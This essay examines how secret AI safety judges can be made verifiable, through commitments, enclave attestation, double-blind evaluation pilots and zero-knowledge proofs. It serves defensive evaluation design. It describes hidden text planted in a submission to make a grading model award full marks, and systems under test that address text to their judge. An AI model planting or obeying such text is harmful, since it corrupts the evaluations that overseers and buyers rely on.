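Epoch's remedy was to prepare 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, readers would have reason to suspect that access had helped. But 50 problems can reveal only a large effect, because if a model would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, chance alone could move its score by about 12 percentage points either way.

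OpenAI's access would have been much less troubling if Epoch had disclosed it when announcing the benchmark, because readers could have discounted the score from the start. The operator of a secret judge can likewise name everyone who has seen or paid for the judge without revealing how it works.

### Scores that nobody can contest

Some people argue that a score nobody can contest should not decide whether a company releases a system or a hospital buys it. Judge models make mistakes, which affect some systems more than others. The people who lose from a mistake are often the most likely to notice it, but if they can't see the verdict or the reasons for it, they can't object, and the mistake remains. Anthropic accepts part of this when it writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

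But a right to contest verdicts would mainly correct wrong flags on harmless answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones. The resulting score is 87.5% safe, 2.5 points below the true figure of 90%. If the developer contests the 45 wrong flags and wins every time, the score rises to 92%, which is 2 points too high. Nobody contests the 20 harmful answers that the judge passed, because the developer benefits from them and the buyer doesn't know about them.

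Appeals also conflict with secrecy, since a developer can't contest a verdict it hasn't seen, and it learns something about the judge from every verdict it sees. An operator could limit what the developer learns by showing it a random 20 of the 125 flagged answers. About seven of the 20 would be wrongly flagged, enough to show that the judge was unreliable on this system. The operator would then have to retire those 20 prompts.

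### Exams and tax audits

One reply is that people accept important decisions from institutions with secret rules. Exam boards, for example, don't show pupils the questions or marking instructions in advance. But in England they publish both after the exam, and pupils can ask to see their marked papers, request a review and then appeal. The operator of a judge can publish old prompts in the same way, but it can't publish the judge itself after each round unless it is willing to replace the judge each time.

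The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps a rule secret for much longer. Its formula, called the discriminant function, scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Staff review the high-scoring returns and decide which to audit. In the 1970s a couple, Philip and Susan Long, used the Freedom of Information Act to seek data behind the formula. Congress responded in 1981 with a law that lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. People who had the formula could write returns that scored just below the level that attracts attention, and MLCommons gives a similar reason for hiding its judge.

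The formula only selects which returns get a closer look. An auditor then has to apply tax law, which is public, and tell the taxpayer what is wrong. Taxpayers who disagree can go to an appeals office within the IRS and then to the Tax Court, where a high score is not evidence that they owe money. A secret safety judge's grade is usually the final decision, so the comparison supports secrecy only if the operator gives the judge a similarly limited role.

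To do that, an operator could use the secret judge to choose which answers people read, and have those people apply a published rubric. In the example, they would read the 125 flagged answers and confirm 80. They would also read a random 200 of the 875 answers that the judge passed, and could expect to find four or five harmful ones. That would suggest about 20 among all 875, which with the 80 confirmed makes about 100, the true number. The estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 20 answers either way, but people would have read 325 answers instead of 1,000. The random sample matters because it covers the mistakes that no developer would appeal. The IRS also audits some returns at random, partly to find out what its formula misses.

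Inspection can also reveal patterns that appeals don't. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University and the Treasury, with access to confidential tax records, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Much of the difference came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, which the IRS selected mostly with automated rules other than the discriminant function. The IRS later confirmed the disparity and said it would change how it chose these audits. A taxpayer who won an appeal would have had one bill corrected, without learning that the IRS's rules selected Black taxpayers more often.

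## Proving what a hidden judge did without revealing it

When the operator of a secret judge publishes a score, readers have to trust that it used the judge it had tested, applied the rubric it had published and did not change the verdicts afterwards. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways to check such claims without seeing the hidden files.

### Fixing the judge in advance

The easiest method is a commitment, which is a published fingerprint of a hidden file. Suppose an operator plans to test ten systems in April. In March, it puts the judge's weights, instructions, threshold and combination rule into one folder, runs the folder through a hash function such as SHA-256, and publishes the result. The function turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and changing one comma in the instructions would change about half of them. To swap judges later without detection,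 the operator would need two folders with the same fingerprint, and finding such a pair by trial and error takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A fingerprint alone can reveal a judge that is easy to guess. If the judge is an unmodified copy of Llama Guard, anybody can fingerprint the popular guard models and look for a match. An operator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the folder and keeping the string secret until it opens the folder for inspection. An operator that randomly draws one of eight public judges can use the same method to commit to the choice before the test and reveal it afterwards, which shows that it didn't pick the judge after seeing the answers.

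A commitment doesn't show that the operator actually used the committed judge. An auditor can check this by using the folder to rerun some of the verdicts. If the operator had altered 1% of 12,000 verdicts, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered verdict about 95% of the time. But a rerun can differ even when the operator altered nothing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a meeting on verification held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the result. If 2% of a judge's verdicts flip by chance, the auditor should expect about six mismatches in 300 from an honest operator. Altering 1% of the verdicts would add only about three more, which would be hard to notice. Researchers are working on making reruns exact, and Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype at the workshop.

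### A machine that signs for what it ran

Attestation lets people check what ran without receiving the files. It requires a protected machine, often called a secure enclave, whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so the data centre's owner can't read it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), people can trust an attestation because they can confirm that its signature came from a genuine chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that anyone can use to check the signature.

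With a safety judge, the procedure could go like this:

1. The operator publishes the fingerprint of the judge's folder and the source code of the program that will run it.
2. The operator starts the program on the protected machine. Each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it.
3. The developer sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a signed report containing the fingerprints and that number, which shows that the report is new and not a recording.
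4. The developer compares the fingerprints with the published ones and then sends its system's answers, encrypted so that only this program can read them.
5. The machine runs the judge and signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the judge, rubric, prompts and answers.

A large judge also needs a graphics processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the graphics processor each produce a report, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification.

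Outsiders can check the public software's fingerprint by rebuilding the software from its source code, but they can't do this with the judge. The signed record therefore shows them only that the same hidden file graded every system. That would still rule out a change of judge as the reason a published rate fell from 8% to 5.3%. It would also stop an operator from showing an auditor a better judge than the one that produces the scores, because the two would have different fingerprints.

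### A design for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency hides the model and the scoring rubric because applicants could otherwise write for the model instead of proposing good research. But a rejected applicant might suspect that the agency used a different model, left out part of the proposal or changed the score.

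In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes signed fingerprints of the approved model, rubric, instructions and software in a log that it can't secretly edit. When a proposal arrives, the agency fingerprints the original file. It then removes hidden material, such as white text meant to make the model give full marks, records what it removed, and fingerprints the cleaned version. A protected machine scores the cleaned version and signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the time and the scores. Anyone with the bundle can check that the machine ran the approved model and rubric, that the applicant's original file matches the one on record, and that nobody altered the scores. A human panel makes the final decision.

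The cleaning step matters for safety judges because a system under test could put text meant for the judge in its answer. An operator who deleted that text without recording it would be grading a different answer from the one users see.

Bicakci describes a design, not a working system, and acknowledges limits to what it would prove. A badly trained model or an unfair rubric would pass every check as long as the agency applied it consistently. Applicants could also learn something about the model from which proposals are funded. An agency that keeps its own list of approved fingerprints has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer that a regulator or another independent body hold the list. If the agency used an open model, which the design allows, the published fingerprint would reveal which one unless the agency added a random string.

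A safety judge's operator doesn't need to hide as much as the agency Bicakci describes. An applicant rejected by that agency can confirm that it used the approved rubric, but can't read the rubric and so can't argue that it was unreasonable. MLCommons already publishes its rubric for AILuminate, so a developer could challenge it as unreasonable.

### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. An outside evaluator normally has to send its prompts to the company that owns the model, and the company could then train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student seeing the exam questions early. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but it almost never does.

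Google DeepMind's partners were MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes PySyft, a program for working with other people's data without seeing it. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, set up AVERI to develop standards for AI audits.

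The partners ran two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own unreleased prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. For the AILuminate test, the model ran on a protected machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. PySyft ran code only after both sides had approved it.

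| Item | Who could see it | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Google DeepMind | AVERI and the Singapore institute |
| Prompts from AILuminate's reserve | MLCommons and AVERI | Google DeepMind |
| Singapore's prompts | The Singapore institute | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini's answers | The evaluator that sent the prompts | Google DeepMind |
| The software that ran Gemini | Google | AVERI, for some parts |

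In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the answers and its own staff graded them, so no judge model, including MLCommons' ensemble, ran on the protected machine. Trask and colleagues don't say how the Singapore institute graded its answers, and they report no scores from either test. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can keep a model and a set of prompts secret from each other, but it is only indirect evidence about judges.

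An evaluator could probably add a judge using the same method. PySyft lets either side submit code with parts blacked out, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the machine. A judge model consists largely of such operations, so a company could let a hidden judge read its model's answers, knowing that the judge couldn't send them anywhere, though it could still give wrong verdicts.

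Google couldn't meet this standard for its own code. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was not inspected. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues write that a protected machine is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" goes further than the technical report supports. Still, Google would have had to defeat its own protections to read the prompts, whereas in an ordinary test it would have received them in plain text.

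The claim to be first depends on the word "proprietary", because in 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute tried a similar method with GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a proxy for Anthropic's own model.

The name "double-blind" is also questionable. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who got the drug. AVERI's staff knew whose model they were grading. "Blind" here means that neither side could see the other's secret, which protects confidentiality but doesn't prevent biased grading. An evaluation blind in the medical sense would hide the system's name from the judge. That might reduce favouritism, although a judge can still favour the style of a related model without knowing its name.

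Running the model on a protected machine slows it by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. They found that the legal agreements and code reviews were the main obstacle.

### How protected machines fail

Attestation moves trust from the judge's operator to the chip maker, the data centre and the people who wrote the software, and all three have had recent problems.

The most direct threat is the theft of a chip's secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of processors with the current type of protection. The attack extracts the root secret behind the processors' signing keys, which would let someone forge a report that an approved judge had run when it hadn't. The AILuminate pilot used an Intel processor, so this particular attack wouldn't have worked on it.

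Other attacks require physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists two from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that insert a device between the processor and its memory. Designers often leave such attacks out of their guarantees. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, puts them out of scope. This would be a serious gap if an operator ran a judge in its own building, because the operator, whom readers want to check, would also have the best chance to tamper with the machine. Renting a machine from a company with no interest in the result would help.

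The failures that have hurt customers were more ordinary. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews companies that run AI models on protected machines to keep customers' prompts private. The security researcher HD Moore sent AI companies prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used them. Phala, which uses only protected machines, was apparently one of the companies exposed. The breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

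At another company, NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the software inside it was vulnerable. A program for serving models had administrative controls with no password, and between November 6 and 8 an attacker reached them through a second bug and ran malicious code. Volunteers had noticed the missing password in August but missed the other steps the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a flaw in a third company's encryption.

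A machine like NEAR AI's could correctly attest that it had started the approved software, even though that software let the attacker in. Attestation of a judge is therefore only as reliable as the review of the code around the judge. Miller found that only one professional audit had covered any of the software these companies relied on.

Size is less of a problem for judges than for the systems they grade. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that protected machines generally can't yet run the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A judge with 8 billion 16-bit weights needs 16 gigabytes, which fits easily on one H100. An operator could collect a large system's answers in the usual way and use the protected machine only for grading. The signed record would then cover the grading but not where the answers came from.

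### Proof without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed judge gave a particular verdict while revealing nothing else about the judge. The proof does not rely on a chip maker.

The operator first rewrites the judge's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers, in which the weights and intermediate results are unknowns. It must show that it knows values that satisfy every equation and match the published commitment. Checking the equations one by one would take as long as running the judge, so the operator combines them into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker picks one of 2⁶¹ points at random, a false claim has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing. The operator also mixes in random numbers so that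 the tested values don't reveal the weights.

Producing such proofs has been extremely slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by the time they need per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). For an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,000 tokens per answer, its figures imply the following:

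| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time to prove one verdict | Time to prove 12,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | 4 minutes | 34 days |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 | 4.5 seconds | 15 hours |

Both systems hide the weights. The newer one ran on a faster graphics processor, which explains part of the improvement. The newer system's figure also comes from a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a small judge might take longer per parameter than the table suggests. An ensemble would multiply the time by its number of members, and a judge that reasons at length before each verdict would take longer too.

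The operator also has to prepare the commitment in a form that the proofs can use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to do this. At that rate, the operator would need 17 to 19 minutes for the same judge, and would have to do this once per version.

In April 2026 Bicakci set zero-knowledge proofs aside as needing too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. That may still be right for a service that has to answer within seconds. But a benchmark operator that publishes grades every few months could wait 15 hours, or prove a few hundred randomly chosen verdicts in well under an hour.

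*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs much less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate result, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the checker then asks to see a few random paths through the calculation. Each check reveals some of the weights, so the method is better suited to an auditor who is allowed to see them than to the public.

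### Letting auditors in and releasing old judges

Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular judge gave a particular verdict. Someone would still have to measure how often the judge is wrong, which requires human labels and access to the judge.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters. With this access to a judge, an auditor could run the kind of automated search that Gao ran on the HarmBench classifier. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work on the company's premises but consider this infeasible for now, so they recommend combining technical safeguards with confidentiality agreements.

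EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried one way of doing this with OpenMined, using a private set of training data in place of a model. The outside evaluator received fake data in the same format as the real data, wrote a search program and tested it on the fake data. EleutherAI read and approved the program, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents, reviewed the results and released only a summary. The program found 79% of the relevant documents for one bacterium and 60% for a respiratory virus, but only 11% of the documents it returned for the virus were relevant.

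The evaluator knew these percentages only because the organisers had already identified the relevant documents. In a real audit nobody would have done that, so auditors need to test their methods beforehand on material they can see. The evaluator also had no proof that the program had run on the promised data. A judge's operator could supply that proof by running the auditor's program on a protected machine that signs the judge's fingerprint. EleutherAI could also inspect the results before releasing them, so an operator who copied the procedure could hold back embarrassing ones unless a contract forbade it.

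Auditors see a judge while it is in use, and the public can see it once the operator retires it. Anyone can then compare the released files' fingerprint with the old commitment, regrade stored answers and look for errors that the auditors missed. Without the commitment, an operator could release a tidied-up version undetected. The prospect of release should also make operators more careful about what they say while a judge is in use.

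But releasing an old judge may help people fool its successor. If the operator fine-tuned both from the same model, they will probably share many faults. To reduce this risk, the operator can delay the release until it has replaced the judge twice, or build the successor from a different model family. Before the release, it can measure the risk by searching for answers that fool the old judge and counting how many also fool the new one. It may also have to limit who can download the stored answers, since some contain the harmful instructions that the test was designed to detect.

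### Putting the parts together

An operator could combine these methods. Before a round of tests, it would publish the rubric, the judge's error rates with their margins, and a commitment to the judge's files and the prompts. It would keep the weights and exact instructions secret, grade on a protected machine, and record every run in a public log. Auditors whom the operator didn't choose would measure and publish the error rates. The operator would release the judge on a date announced in advance, perhaps two years after retiring it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), supports the public part of this plan by asking evaluators to share enough for readers to understand and trust the results.

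A developer that wants a better grade than its system deserves can't install the judge as a filter, because it has no copy. It also can't try many versions in private, because the log would record each attempt. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the best result. With a log, readers would see 27 entries. The developer might instead submit an unusually cautious version and sell a less cautious one. But if it also ran the product on protected machines, customers could compare the product's fingerprint with the tested version's.

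The developer can still practise on a similar judge, and nothing in the arrangement stops tricks that work on that judge from working on the hidden one. The best defence is for auditors to label some of each system's answers, measure the judge's error rates on them, and use those rates to correct the system's score. This works whether the developer cheated or its system merely writes in a style that the judge scores too highly, so nobody has to prove that the developer meant to cheat.

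A careless evaluator may instead load last year's judge, use the wrong threshold or cut answers off at the wrong length. The signed record would show any of these mistakes if the settings were in the committed folder. It wouldn't show that the judge had always been bad at recognising harmful stories, because the evaluator would have committed to a judge that already had that fault. Auditors might find the fault, and outsiders could look for it once the operator released the judge, but by then people would have relied on the scores for years. A careless evaluator might also leave a control without a password, as NEAR AI did, and the signed record would still look normal.

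A dishonest evaluator that wanted to favour one company couldn't switch judges after seeing the answers or edit the verdicts, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. But it could run the test several times and log only the result it liked, because a protected machine doesn't necessarily keep a record of earlier runs after a restart. To prevent this, someone else would have to keep the log, and the machine would have to register each run there before it received any answers.

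The evaluator could also choose a biased judge from the start and commit to it openly, and every signature would be valid. Only comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, separately for each company's system, would reveal the bias, so the evaluator would try to pick friendly auditors or restrict what they could ask. The evaluator could instead secretly give the favoured company a copy of the judge's weights. No commitment, attestation or proof can detect this, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint. An unusually high false-safe rate for that company's system would be suspicious, but the company could have achieved the same result by practising on a similar judge.

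Finally, a dishonest evaluator could refuse to release the judge on the promised date, or claim to have lost the files. To guard against this, the evaluator could be required to deposit an encrypted copy with one independent body and the key with another before the first test. The auditors would check that the copy matched the commitment, and the two bodies would jointly publish the judge on the promised date.
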